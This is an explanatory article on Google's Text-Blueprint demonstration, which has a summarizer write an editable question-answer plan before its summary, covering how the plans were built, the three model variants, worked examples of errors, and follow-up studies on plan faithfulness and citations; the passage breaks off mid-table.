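# Text-Blueprint, a platform for inspecting and editing a model's plan before it writes

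## What Text-Blueprint is and how its models learned to plan

Text-Blueprint is a web demonstration of a summarizer that writes a plan before it writes its text. The user types a question and the system fetches web pages about it. A language model then writes a list of questions, usually with short answers, called the *blueprint*, followed by a summary based on that list. Users can read the blueprint beside the summary and, in two of the three modes, change it and have the summary rewritten. Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023) at Google Research described the platform in *Text-Blueprint*, a paper for the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), held in Dubrovnik in May 2023.

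Shashi Narayan, a research scientist at Google in London, is the third of the demonstration paper's nine authors, after Fantine Huot and Joshua Maynez. The same nine people wrote the paper that sets out the underlying method, *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, with Narayan as first author. They released it as a preprint in 2022 and published it in 2023 in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. "Conditional generation" means producing text from a given input. The task here is query-focused summarization, which condenses a set of documents to answer a user's question. Narayan also led a 2021 paper on a simpler kind of plan, made of names. The demonstration paper illustrates the system with examples, and the measurements are in the method paper.

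### Fluent summaries, unsupported content

By 2020 neural networks could write summaries that read well, but they often added things their sources did not contain. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happened. Trained annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by different systems and one by a journalist. They marked as hallucinated any words that the article did not support. Depending on the system, 73 to 79 percent of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked.

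The hallucinations came in two kinds. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system called Khan a "former London mayor", an intrinsic hallucination, which misuses material from the article. Another renamed Goldsmith "Nigel", an extrinsic hallucination, which adds material not found in the article. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source documents support a text. It differs from truth because the sources may be wrong and an unsupported addition may be right. A third system correctly dated the election to 2016 although the article gave no year, but over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

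The journalists' own summaries did no better, at 77 percent. The dataset uses each article's introductory sentence as its summary, and journalists put background there that the rest of the article never repeats. Training on such pairs rewards a model for adding information that its source doesn't contain. Hallucination rates can be much lower on other material. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites an analysis by Falke and colleagues that found hallucinations in 25 percent of summaries from three systems. ROUGE, the field's standard score, measures word overlap between a generated summary and a human-written one. It was little help in spotting hallucinations, since its rank correlation with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness was 0.2 or less.

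These systems also gave no reason for what they included. They turned documents into prose in one step, so a reader who found an odd claim could not tell whether the model had misread a page or chosen the wrong fact to report. In the method paper, Narayan and colleagues list this opacity as a problem alongside hallucination, because it makes errors hard to trace and the systems hard to adapt to a particular user's needs.

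### FROST, a plan made of names

*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier remedy called FROST. A FROST model first writes a chain of names, dates and numbers, and then the summary. To make the training data, the researchers extracted these items, in order, from each human-written summary and put the chain in front of it. They then fine-tuned PEGASUS, an existing Google summarization model, to write both the chain and the summary.

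The decoder, the part of the model that writes, produces the chain and the summary as one continuous text. A person or a program can therefore edit the chain and make the decoder continue from the edited version. This is called decoder prompting, and Text-Blueprint's editing depends on it. The FROST paper applies decoder prompting after deleting every item in the chain that does not occur in the source article. For a report about the football club Walsall, the model planned "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" and wrote that Walsall had signed Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. The player was Luke Leahy. After "Liam" and "two" were deleted, the model wrote that Walsall had signed "Leahy on a free transfer", which left out the wrong first name but added a detail that was not in the chain.

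Annotators then graded faithfulness from 1 to 5 on two sets of 50 articles. On the harder set, where the human-written summaries used names or numbers missing from the article, deletion raised the average from 3.31 to 3.53, and from 3.55 to 3.85 for a model trained only on summaries whose names and numbers all occurred in the article. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the difference between 3.31 and 3.85 is. On the easier set, no difference between systems was significant. The evidence for deleting unsupported names is therefore favorable but modest, and strongest when deletion is combined with cleaner training data. The paper also states clearly that planning does not by itself make a summary faithful, since a model that learned from summaries with unsupported names will plan unsupported names.

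### From names to questions

A chain of names determines which people and things a summary mentions, but not what it claims about them. The error about Sadiq Khan would pass FROST's check because "Sadiq Khan" and "London" both occur in the article. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021), which describes a way to replace unsupported names in finished summaries, also suggests that correct names may not be enough to make a summary faithful.

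A question paired with its answer shows how the items in a plan are related, which a chain of them does not. "Ford" and "1969" in a chain could belong to many different claims, but the question "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" with the answer "Ford" makes a single claim that a reader can check. The format also suits people who know nothing about language models, since anyone can read a question and most can think of another.

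The idea has its background in the linguistic theory of *questions under discussion*, which holds that a text answers a series of mostly unstated questions. Van Kuppevelt, in *Discourse structure, topicality and questioning* (1995, online 2008), held that the topic of a stretch of text is given by the explicit or implicit question it answers. For Roberts, an utterance is relevant if and only if it addresses the question under discussion. *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing* (2025) explains that the questions form a hierarchy, in which one question can give rise to another and the answers to several can together answer a larger one.

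Blueprints borrow from this theory the idea that a list of questions can record both what a text says and in what order. They don't implement the theory itself. They are flat lists, with no sub-questions under a main question, and Narayan and colleagues say they don't follow any single version of it.

### How the training plans were made

Summarization datasets pair documents with summaries but contain no plans, so the plans had to be created by working backwards from the finished, human-written summaries. The worked example is a short Wikipedia passage that describes the Shelby Mustang as a high-performance version of the Ford Mustang, built by Shelby American from 1965 to 1968 and by Ford from 1969 to 1970. The passage adds that after Ford introduced its fifth-generation Mustang in 2005, the Shelby name returned on a new model that Ford designed and built.

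First, a standard language-processing tool picked out the noun phrases and names in the passage as possible answers. The 11-billion-parameter version of the T5 model then wrote a question for each answer. It had been trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to predict a question from a passage and its answer. For the Mustang passage, this process produced 18 question-answer pairs, many of them near-duplicates.

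The *round-trip* filter has a question-answering model answer each question, and discards the question-answer pair if the model's answer differs from the original. It removed two pairs. One had 1970 as the last year in which Shelby American built the car, but the year in the passage is 1968. In the other, the question was which event in 2005 had led to the revival, and the answer was only "the introduction", a fragment of the right phrase.

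The *rheme* filter then narrowed down the remaining sixteen pairs. Linguists use "rheme" for the part of a sentence that carries new information, which writers tend to put after what is already known. The filter splits the summary at punctuation and at words such as "and", "which" and "by", so that each piece holds roughly one claim. For each piece, it keeps the pair whose answer is furthest to the right, choosing the longest answer if several tie. The Mustang passage has six pieces, so six pairs remained.

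*Coverage*, the last filter, removes overlap between pairs. It treats the summary as a bag of words, picks the pair that shares the most words with it, crosses those words out, and repeats until no remaining pair shares a word with what is left. This step removed two more pairs.

| Question after the rheme filter | Answer | Coverage filter |
|---|---|---|
| The Shelby Mustang is a high performance variant of what? | the Ford Mustang | dropped |
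| Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1965 to 1968? | Shelby American | dropped |
| During what years was the Shelby Mustang built by Shelby American? | 1965 to 1968 | kept |
| Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970? | Ford | kept |
| In what year was the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang introduced? | 2005 | kept |
| What was the Shelby Mustang revived as? | a new high-performance model | kept |

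Finally, the procedure sorts the surviving pairs by where their answers occur in the summary. In the published plan, the question about Ford comes before the one about 1965 to 1968, although the passage covers those periods in the opposite order. This is probably because "Ford" already occurs in "Ford Mustang" at the very start.

These rules are crude, but the filtering matters a good deal. Training a model on plans that had skipped both the rheme and the coverage filter lowered the ROUGE score of its summaries from 50.9 to 18.1. Skipping only one of the two lowered the score by less than four points. The paper does not explain the collapse, but unfiltered plans are long and may have left too little room for the summary. Putting the pairs in random order hardly affected the summaries and mainly made the predicted plans worse.

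The example also shows how much a plan can leave out. No surviving pair covers what a Shelby Mustang is, which the passage explains first, or that Ford designed and built the revived car. A model trained on such examples learns to write summaries that contain somewhat more than their plans.

A training blueprint describes a summary that already existed, and does not record how the writer chose the facts. The filters compare the question-answer pairs with that summary rather than with the source documents. If the human-written summary contains a claim that the documents do not support, the plan can contain it too, as in FROST. The trained model writes its plan before the summary, but it has learned to produce an outline of the summary it is about to write.

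### Plan and summary as one output

Let *d* be the input, which is the user's question joined to the documents. Let *b* be the blueprint, an ordered list of pairs (*q*₁, *a*₁), …, (*q*ₘ, *a*ₘ), and *s* the summary. The model reads *d* and writes *b*;*s*, the plan followed directly by the summary, with a marker in front of each. In terms of probabilities,

*p*(*b*, *s* | *d*) = *p*(*b* | *d*) × *p*(*s* | *b*, *d*).

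The last factor matters most because it makes the summary depend on both the plan and the documents. An alternative that was considered, *p*(*s* | *b*), would have made the summary depend on the plan alone. Everything in the summary would then have had to come through the plan, but every plan would have had to be accurate and complete, and automatically made plans are neither. A two-stage pipeline that wrote the plan first, then the summary from the plan and the documents, reached a ROUGE score of 46.3 on the data later used for Text-Blueprint, against 59.0 for the model that writes both together.

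The plan has less control over the summary when the decoder can still access the documents. The decoder can take details from them that the plan never mentioned, and training makes it likely, but not certain, that the summary will follow the plan. The FROST paper acknowledges that its summaries are "not strictly constrained" to their chains of names, and expresses the hope that training will make the two match.

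The method paper's models write each answer before its question because the more natural order, with the question first, produced worse summaries. Those summaries had a ROUGE score of 48.8, compared with 50.9 when the answer came first. Huot and colleagues, however, put the question first in their own description of the plan.

### The base model and its training data

All three versions in the demonstration start from LongT5, which Guo, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) designed for long inputs. An ordinary Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. LongT5 compares each token only with its 127 neighbors on either side and with one condensed token for each block of 16 in the whole input. For a 4,096-token input, that is about 510 comparisons per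 token instead of 4,096. LongT5's initial training also suits the task because it resembles summarizing. The designers removed the most important sentences from web documents and trained the model to write them back.

Huot and colleagues fine-tuned the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, to read at most 4,096 tokens and write at most 512. The documents for one question average about 13,000 words, so the model can read less than a third of a typical input. The 512 output tokens must hold both the plan and the summary, and in the training data, adding the plan raises the average output length from 114 words to 273.

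Kulkarni, Chammas and colleagues built the training data, AQuaMuSe, automatically (*AQUAMUSE*, 2020). They took real Google queries for which human raters had marked a Wikipedia paragraph as the answer, and used that paragraph as the summary. For source documents, they searched 355 million web pages for sentences close in meaning to those in the paragraph, excluding near-exact copies, and kept up to seven pages per query. A page could qualify by matching only part of the paragraph, and only three quarters of a paragraph's sentences needed a match. When raters checked a sample, a majority judged 85 percent of the matched sentences relevant. The first release held 5,519 examples, and the method paper used a later version with 8,162. The summaries in that version stay close to their sources, with only 2 percent of their words absent from the documents. Their plans average about eight pairs.

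For every training example, the search started from the summary the model had to write and picked pages that resembled it. In the demonstration, no such summary exists beforehand, so the search uses only the user's question.

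## Using the platform, from query to revised summary

Users work through the Text-Blueprint screen from left to right. A menu on the left lets them choose the end-to-end, iterative or interactive model. The middle panel has a search bar, with the retrieved web documents beneath it. On the right, the plan appears in a box above the summary. The controls depend on the chosen model.

After choosing a model, the user types a question, such as "What is the Titanic known for?" An off-the-shelf retrieval program finds web pages and ranks their passages by relevance to the question. The system then extracts the text of the best-ranking pages and formats it like the model's training data. Each page appears in its own tab, with its web address at the top.

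These documents are the only material on the screen that a user can check the plan against. However, the tabs can hold more text than the model can read, so a user may find a fact there that was not in the model's input.

The model writes a plan and a summary, which appear together. In the Titanic example that Huot and colleagues use to introduce the screen, the plan includes questions about what kind of ship the Titanic is and what it hit that made it sink. With the end-to-end or interactive model, the user can click on parts of the plan to include or exclude them and then regenerate the summary.

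### How an edited plan changes the summary

The edit works by decoder prompting, as in FROST. A decoder writes one token at a time, choosing each token based on the documents *d* and everything already written. The system replaces the decoder's own plan *b* with the revised plan *b*′, so the new summary *s* comes from *p*(*s* | *b*′, *d*) instead of *p*(*s* | *b*, *d*). Narayan and colleagues can therefore change what a summary covers, and in what order, without retraining the model.

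Decoder prompting rewrites the whole summary, not just the sentence the user meant to change. In an appendix example from Huot and colleagues, the user changed only the last of seven questions about the Statue of Liberty. The new summary answered the new question, but it also lost the end of a sentence about the ceremony at which France presented the statue. Users who edit a plan therefore need to reread the whole summary to catch unintended changes.

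Some other controllable summarizers, such as CTRLSum, take the user's guidance through the encoder, which reads the input. The blueprint models take it through the decoder, which writes the output, so they can write the first plan without help from a person or another program. This suits people new to a topic, who would struggle to outline a summary from scratch but can usually pick what they want from a list.

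### The three models

The **end-to-end model** writes all its question-answer pairs first and then the whole summary. The user sees the complete plan, including the answers, and can remove any pair. The interface doesn't let the user reword a question or replace its answer, but Narayan and colleagues did both in an end-to-end plan in the method paper, and the model followed the new version.

The end-to-end model has a drawback: its plan and summary share the 512 output tokens. That should normally be enough for the web queries in the training data, but longer plans can exceed the limit. The method paper also tested the models on transcripts of television episodes, where the human-written summaries average 127 words alone and 598 words with their plans, which is more than 512 tokens can hold. For one episode of the crime series *CSI*, the end-to-end model wrote a 33-word summary and the iterative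 model wrote a 90-word one.

The **iterative model** plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next. At each step it produces a small plan *b*ᵢ₊₁ and a sentence *s*ᵢ₊₁ from the documents and the sentences already written, *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ. When the method paper's version wrote about the author Abraham Verghese, it first planned two pairs, one giving Ethiopia as his birthplace and the other India as his parents' country of origin. It put both facts into one sentence before planning questions about his novel *Cutting for Stone*.

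The decoder receives the earlier sentences but not the earlier questions. A long plan therefore cannot leave too little room for the summary, but the model can easily repeat a question. On the web queries, annotators judged 40 percent of the model's question-answer pairs redundant, compared with 7 percent in the plans made from human-written summaries.

Huot and colleagues describe no editing controls for the iterative model. The model can continue from an edited plan, as it did in the method paper's experiments after pairs were removed automatically. Manual editing might be more awkward, though, because changing the plan for the second sentence could alter every sentence after it.

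The **interactive model** is new in the demonstration. Its plan contains only questions, because users cannot be expected to know the answers to questions they think up themselves. Someone who asks when a film came out, for example, usually doesn't know the date. A question with a blank answer would also be unlike anything in the end-to-end model's training data.

Huot and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a separate model on the same training plans with the answers left out. It writes a list of questions, then a summary that answers them from the documents. Users can keep or drop its questions, and an extra text box lets them type their own. The end-to-end model might have been able to fill in the missing answers instead, since each answer follows its question in the demonstration, but the paper does not discuss this. Because the question-only plan contains no answers, users first see them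 in the finished summary and cannot catch a wrong one beforehand. Neither paper reports measurements for this model, and the method paper's scores for the other two models may not apply to it.

| Model | What the plan shows | Edits the screen allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Questions and answers for the whole summary | Keep or drop pairs | Plan and summary share one length limit |
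| Iterative | Questions and answers, sentence by sentence | None described | Users cannot correct the plan |
| Interactive | Questions only | Keep or drop questions, type new ones | Users cannot check answers in the plan |

The end-to-end model is the sensible place to start for an ordinary query. Annotators in the method paper compared summaries three at a time, and on web queries they ranked the end-to-end model's summary best in 39 percent of cases and the iterative model's in 30 percent. A LongT5 model that wrote no plan was ranked best more often, at 49 percent, but its lead over the end-to-end model was not statistically significant. On television transcripts, the iterative model was ranked best in 44 percent of cases and the end-to-end model in 26 percent, so the iterative model makes more sense for long or crowded material. The interactive model is for users who already know what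 else they want to ask. For unfamiliar topics, Huot and colleagues suggest the end-to-end model may work better because it supplies the questions.

### "Why is the sky blue?"

For this query, the end-to-end model wrote a plan of eight question-answer pairs, and Huot and colleagues report that the first was wrong. The first pair appears to be the one in which the question asks what scatters light less than air molecules do, and the answer is "the Sun". The Sun is the source of the light, and the sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light more than red light, so the comparison should be between colors.

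The question is fluent, and nearly any web page about the color of the sky will mention the Sun, so a program that checked only whether each answer occurs in the documents would have accepted this pair. A person who reads the plan carefully can see that the pair makes no sense and click to remove it.

The example includes two summaries, of 25 and 79 words, made from different selections of pairs. Neither contains the faulty claim or uses a pair about what adds color to the sky. The other six pairs, with their questions shortened, match the two summaries as follows.

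| Question | Answer | In the short summary | In the long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What wavelengths do violet and blue light have? | the shortest wavelengths | yes | yes |
| What appears blue during the day? | the sky | yes | yes |
| Which light has the longest wavelength? | red light | no | yes |
| When, besides dawn, is the Sun low? | dusk | no | yes |
| What travels farther through the atmosphere and appears red? | the light | no | yes |
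| What does the atmosphere absorb? | the shorter wavelengths | no | yes |

The short summary explains only why the daytime sky is blue, while the long one also covers sunrise and sunset, when light takes a longer path through the air and loses its shorter wavelengths. The paper describes no control for word count, so the user sets the length by choosing how much to cover. This control is rough because question-answer pairs add different amounts of text. The pair whose answer is just "the sky", for example, adds most of the explanation because its full question includes the point about blue and red light.

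The long summary also says that orange light reaches our eyes at sunset, although no pair in the plan mentions orange.

Huot and colleagues say that selecting the pairs gave a better summary than the model would have written otherwise. But they do not show the summary from the full plan, so readers cannot tell whether the error about the Sun would have appeared in it.

### "What is the Titanic known for?"

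Here the user works with the interactive model to add something the plan lacks. The model proposes seven questions, all about the ship: what kind of ship it was, which line operated it, where it sank, when it sank, what it hit, on which voyage this happened, and which passenger liner was the largest afloat when it entered service.

The Titanic is also known for a film, and the user adds two questions about it: "When did the Titanic movie with DiCaprio come out?" and "Who played the female lead in the Titanic movie?" The plan contains no answers so that users can ask about things they may not know, such as the film's release year and female lead. The system gives the extended list to the decoder, which writes a new summary. According to Huot and colleagues, the new summary contains information that the original did not.

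With the end-to-end model, the user could only have chosen among the pairs the model had already written. If none concerned the film, the user would have had to start again with a new query.

Adding a question changes the plan but apparently not the documents, since the paper describes no second search. Facts about the film must therefore come from the pages fetched for the original query or from what the model learned in training. "What is the Titanic known for?" is broad enough that some of those pages may well discuss the film. A question further from the original query would be riskier, because the model might write an answer that none of the documents support. Before adding a question, the user can check the tabs for an answer.

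### What Google released

According to the demonstration paper, Google will release the code and checkpoints (saved copies of the trained models) on its research GitHub. The paper links to a short demonstration video but gives no address for the platform itself. In the preprint of the method paper, Narayan and colleagues also promise models, training data and predictions, in a folder named "text-blueprint" in one of Google's repositories. The published version appears to link to a different Google repository.

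It is unclear whether Google kept these promises. Google's own page for the paper by Huot and colleagues has no link to code or a working version of the platform, and neither does the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, the field's main paper archive.

The video is easier to trace, since the Anthology entry lists a video file alongside the paper, and Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists a Text-Blueprint presentation under Fantine Huot's name. The demonstration paper gives public links to the original LongT5 checkpoints and the retrieval program. A team with enough computing power could use these to build a similar system, but it would have to recreate the training plans and fine-tune the models again.

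## Reading a plan and the errors it shows or hides

Huot and colleagues treat the blueprint as an explanation as well as a means of editing. They write that it gives the reader "a question-answer explanation for each proposition" in the summary. A reader who doubts a statement can look for the question-answer pair behind it and see whether the model went wrong in choosing what to report or only in wording it.

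In the method paper, Narayan and colleagues write that "if the plan is erroneous, then the summary will be too." Tracing an error depends on the converse. A reader who finds a false statement in the summary can trace it only if the plan contains a matching false pair, and it won't if the model added the statement while writing. For the plan to reveal an error the reader has not yet noticed, the false pair must also be recognizable as a mistake.

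### How closely the summaries follow their plans

Narayan and colleagues had three trained annotators compare plans with summaries, using 100 examples each from the web queries, the television transcripts, and a dataset of opening sections of Wikipedia articles. For each question-answer pair, the annotators decided whether the summary mentioned it and, if so, whether the summary contradicted it. They also graded how much information the summary added to its plan, from 1 (nothing new) to 3 (a lot).

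| | End-to-end model | Iterative model | Human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web queries: pairs absent from the summary | 6.3% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Web queries: pairs contradicted | 4.1% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Web queries: new information | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| Television: pairs absent from the summary | 26.6% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| Television: pairs contradicted | 5.3% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Television: new information | 1.76 | 1.53 | 1.39 |

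The plans in the last column came from the summaries themselves, so in principle each summary should contain every pair in its plan and contradict none. The few failures there probably reflect badly generated questions and borderline judgments, and they roughly indicate the lowest failure rate a model could reach. Both models come close to that rate on web queries. If the end-to-end model's plans have about eight pairs, like the training plans, its figures amount to just under one missing or contradicted pair per summary.

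On television transcripts, the end-to-end model left out more than a quarter of what it had planned, probably because the long plans used up most of the output limit. The omissions don't make the summary false, but a user who treats the plan as an outline will expect facts that never appear.

The scores for new information matter most for tracing errors, since a statement from outside the plan has no question-answer pair behind it. On web queries, the models added about as much new information as the human writers did, as one would expect after training on plans that leave things out. For example, the first sentence of the iterative model's text about Abraham Verghese says that his parents were teachers from Kerala, which its plan does not mention. The annotators graded the amount of new information but not its accuracy, so the study does not show how many errors enter this way.

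The study also tested a *multi-task* model, which Text-Blueprint does not offer. This model writes only the answers before the summary and generates the questions in a separate pass, so the summary never depends on the questions. On web queries, 13.2 percent of its question-answer pairs were absent from the summary and 13.6 percent contradicted it. The contradiction rate was more than three times the end-to-end model's, which supports the decision to write the full plan first.

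Repetition is the easiest fault to spot in a plan, and it makes the plan tedious to read without misleading anyone about the facts. In the demonstration paper's appendix, the plan for "Is software engineer a good job?" asks for the average salary twice in identical words. This seems to happen often, since the figure reported for redundant pairs is 40 percent for the iterative model on web queries. That may be the percentage of plans with some repetition, not the percentage of pairs, because the annotators judged whether a plan had redundant pairs. If the measure counted pairs, the 95.7 percent reported for plans made from human-written television summaries would leave about one useful pair in a typical plan of 28. Narayan and colleagues attribute the repetition to their question generator, which produces differently worded pairs with the same meaning.

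### When the plan is false

Later in the text about Verghese, the plan and the summary agree and are both wrong. The model planned the question "In what year did Cutting for Stone win the Man Booker Prize?" with the answer 2007, and then wrote that the novel had won the prize that year. *Cutting for Stone* came out in 2009. The 2007 prize went to Anne Enright's *The Gathering*, according to the Booker Prizes' page *The Man Booker Prize 2007*.

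A reader can trace this error from the sentence to its question-answer pair and see that the model had already made it when planning. The reader has to check the source documents to find out whether the claim came from a web page or the model invented it. The question also assumes the prize was won, so a reader who checks only whether 2007 is the right year will miss the false part.

The same model writes the plan and the summary from the same documents, so there is no obvious reason why the plan should be more accurate. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), Grenander, Varia and colleagues tested whether planning reduces hallucination in summaries of long narratives. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, to summarize short stories averaging about 7,600 tokens. Some versions used question-answer plans made much like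 those in the method paper. Others used lists of the story's main events in short sentences, or events and questions together. To make the event plans for the training data, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model from Anthropic, extract events from human-written summaries.

Models were trained on each kind of plan in two ways. The end-to-end models wrote a plan and then a summary. The multi-task models learned to write plans and summaries as separate tasks, so their summaries did not depend on a written plan.

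Two of the paper's authors then judged summaries of five stories. They split each summary into minimal claims and measured faithfulness as the share of claims that the story supported. Coverage is the share of the story's main events that the summary includes, and grounding is the share of the plan's points that appear in the summary.

| Plan | Faithfulness | Coverage | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
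| None | 75% | 47% | – |
| Question-answer, end-to-end | 68% | 37% | 70% |
| Question-answer, multi-task | 78% | 56% | 14% |
| Events, end-to-end | 74% | 43% | 92% |
| Events, multi-task | 74% | 57% | 72% |
| Events and questions, end-to-end | 71% | 38% | 98% |
| Events and questions, multi-task | 77% | 64% | 65% |
| Events, supplied by Claude | 85% | 74% | 88% |

Among models without outside help, the most faithful scored 78 percent, but its summaries contained only 14 percent of its plan points. If planning helped that model, it did so during training rather than by giving the summary an outline. The end-to-end event models followed their plans, at 92 and 98 percent, but were no more faithful than the model without a plan. Grenander and colleagues found that the plans contained hallucinations about as often as the summaries did, so a model that followed its plan closely also repeated the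 plan's mistakes.

Faulty training plans are unlikely to be the main reason the small model planned things that did not happen, at least for the event plans. The model learned from plans Claude wrote for the stories, and when Grenander and colleagues checked a sample of these, about 98 percent of the points were true to the human-written summaries.

The multi-task event model wrote its plans and summaries separately, yet the summaries contained 72 percent of the points in the plans, presumably because any two accounts of the same story overlap. High agreement between plans and summaries in Narayan and colleagues' study is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the summaries came from their plans.

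In the last test, Grenander and colleagues replaced the end-to-end event model's own plans with Claude's. Faithfulness rose from 74 to 85 percent and coverage from 43 to 74 percent. A better plan can evidently produce a better summary, though some of the gain in coverage may have come from having more room for the summary, since the model's own plans sometimes grew so long that they crowded it out. Even with a nearly accurate plan, about 15 percent of the claims had no support in the story, and the model tended to follow the plan and then add invented material.

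Five stories are far too few to show that the differences between 68, 75 and 78 percent are real, and the judges were not independent of the paper. The automatic measures of faithfulness also disagreed. Stories are a hard case because a model must keep track of characters and events over many pages, while the summaries of web documents in Text-Blueprint's training data stay close to the wording of their sources. Grenander and colleagues also reported no results for an iterative version, having tried one with event plans and dropped it after poor scores. Their results do not rule out a benefit from planning on web queries, but they show that a summary can follow its plan almost perfectly and still be unfaithful.

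### Errors a reader cannot see

A question-only plan from the interactive model gives the reader even less to check. In the demonstration paper's appendix, the model's plan for a summary about the Statue of Liberty consists of seven questions, none of which looks wrong. They cover who proposed the statue, who designed it and when, what it was meant to represent, who France presented it to and in what city, and what Gustave Eiffel helped build.

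The summary, however, contains at least three errors. It says Eiffel helped build the pedestal, but he designed the iron structure inside the statue, and the American architect Richard Morris Hunt designed the pedestal, according to the National Park Service's *Constructing Liberty*. The summary also says the French marshal Nicolas Luckner presented the statue to the American ambassador, Levi Morton, on July 4, 1881. The National Park Service dates the presentation to July 4, 1884, and its *Completion and Presentation of the Statue* names Ferdinand de Lesseps, the builder of the Suez Canal, as the presenter. Luckner was a real marshal of France, but he died in 1794.

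The plan includes a reasonable question about Eiffel but no answer, and the summary answers it incorrectly. An end-to-end plan would have put an answer such as "the pedestal" next to that question, where a reader could have challenged it. Answers would not have exposed the wrong date or the wrong presenter, because no question covers when the ceremony took place or who presented the statue. The summary also omits the year of the design, which the second question asks for.

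The user then replaced the question about Eiffel with "How was the Statue of Liberty transported to New York City?" The new summary drops the pedestal and answers the new question only loosely, mentioning that the statue was transported and reconstructed but not that it crossed the Atlantic in pieces aboard a French naval ship. The date is still 1881. The model also shortened the sentence about the ceremony without being asked, which removed Luckner's name and, by chance, a falsehood. Huot and colleagues use the example to show that edits can steer a summary's content, and do not discuss whether the summary is accurate.

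How easily a reader can spot an error depends on where it appears in the plan and on what the reader knows. An attentive reader can reject the faulty pair about the Sun in the sky example without looking anything up. The Man Booker claim is part of the question, so it would be visible even in a question-only plan, but it sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't know the prize's history. People who want a summary of an unfamiliar topic are the least likely to catch that kind of mistake.

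### Plans with citations

A reader who cannot judge a claim from memory can still check it if the summary cites the right source. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) combined question-only plans with numbered references to the retrieved passages. Five of the paper's seven authors had worked on Text-Blueprint, and the models again use LongT5 and the AQuaMuSe web queries. To create training examples, the researchers used a classifier to find the passage that best supported each sentence of a human-written summary, then added a citation pointing to that passage.

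Text-Blueprint uses two kinds of plan, each with one question per summary sentence. In the *abstractive* version, the model writes its own questions. In the *extractive* version, every input passage comes with five questions it might answer, and the model learns to build its plan by copying from these. Each copied question can be traced to a passage, so the plan is less likely to include one the documents cannot answer. This version takes more computing, because another model must first generate questions for every passage.

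Fierro and colleagues measured citation quality with AutoAIS, the share of cited sentences that a classifier labels as supported by the passages they cite. The score was 72.6 percent without a plan, 74.2 percent with abstractive plans and 74.4 percent with extractive ones. The cited passages contained answers to 92 percent of the questions in abstractive plans and 98 percent of those in extractive plans.

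Human judges, who checked summaries for 50 queries, gave much lower scores than the automatic evaluation. They found that the cited passages fully supported 47 percent of sentences written without a plan, 49 percent with abstractive plans and 58 percent with extractive plans. The extractive model's lead is statistically significant, so the link between questions and passages seems to matter more than having a plan at all. Even so, the judges found that 37 percent of that model's sentences had no support in the cited passages. The automatic scores may be too high because the same kind of classifier chose the citations in the training data and graded the results.

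Citations also worked better in the summary than in the plan. When Fierro and colleagues moved them from the summary's sentences to the abstractive plan's questions, AutoAIS fell from 74.2 to 61.5 percent. A user would therefore do better to follow the references in the summary than those in the blueprint.

An answer with good citations can also be a poor answer. On two other question-answering datasets, judges found 88 percent of the abstractive model's sentences fully supported, against 77 percent for a 2023 version of ChatGPT. But the abstractive model scored lower, 17.3 to ChatGPT's 24.4, on automatic tests of whether the answers contained the right information, averaged over those two datasets and a third. In the Statue of Liberty example, a citation would give the reader a passage to check for Luckner's name, but the reader would still have to open it.

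### Planning that leaves no written trace

Even an accurate, well-cited plan does not fully record how a model produced its summary, since the decoder also draws on the documents directly. Models can also plan without writing anything down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model continued with "an" rather than "a" because it already represented the word "accountant" internally, and suppressing such representations made it worse at choosing "an". This ability grew with model size, although even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. The paper did not examine LongT5, so how much Text-Blueprint's models plan this way is unknown.

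## Editing a plan and checking whether the text obeys

Huot and colleagues report no user study of Text-Blueprint. They show edited plans beside the resulting summaries, but leave measuring what happens when people remove, reorder or add questions to future work. They also give no scores for the interactive model, the only one that accepts a user's own questions. They expect editing by hand to improve accuracy more than automatic filtering does, since a person can also remove wrong answers and irrelevant questions, but they did not test this.

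The nearest substitute is an experiment by Narayan and colleagues in which a program edited the plan, much as in the earlier FROST work on names. The program removed every question-answer pair whose question could not be answered from the source documents, and the model then wrote a new summary from the remaining plan.

### Deleting what the source cannot answer

The experiment measured faithfulness with an entailment score. A classifier takes the documents *D* and one summary sentence *s*ᵢ, and returns *E* = 1 if it puts the probability that the sentence follows from the documents above one half, and 0 otherwise. For a summary of *n* sentences, the score is the average:

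*F*(*s*) = (1/*n*) × [*E*(*D*, *s*₁) + … + *E*(*D*, *s*ₙ)].

Long documents don't fit into the classifier, so it processes them in pieces and keeps the highest score. A sentence that combines facts from two distant passages can therefore fail even if the documents support both facts. On a separate set of summaries, the score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with human ratings of faithfulness, which is good for an automatic measure.

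| Data and model | Entailment, original plan | Entailment, after deletion | ROUGE, original plan | ROUGE, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web queries, no plan | 82.5 | – | 61.4 | – |
| Web queries, end-to-end | 83.6 | 84.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Web queries, iterative | 84.8 | 85.5 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Wikipedia openings, no plan | 56.1 | – | 41.0 | – |
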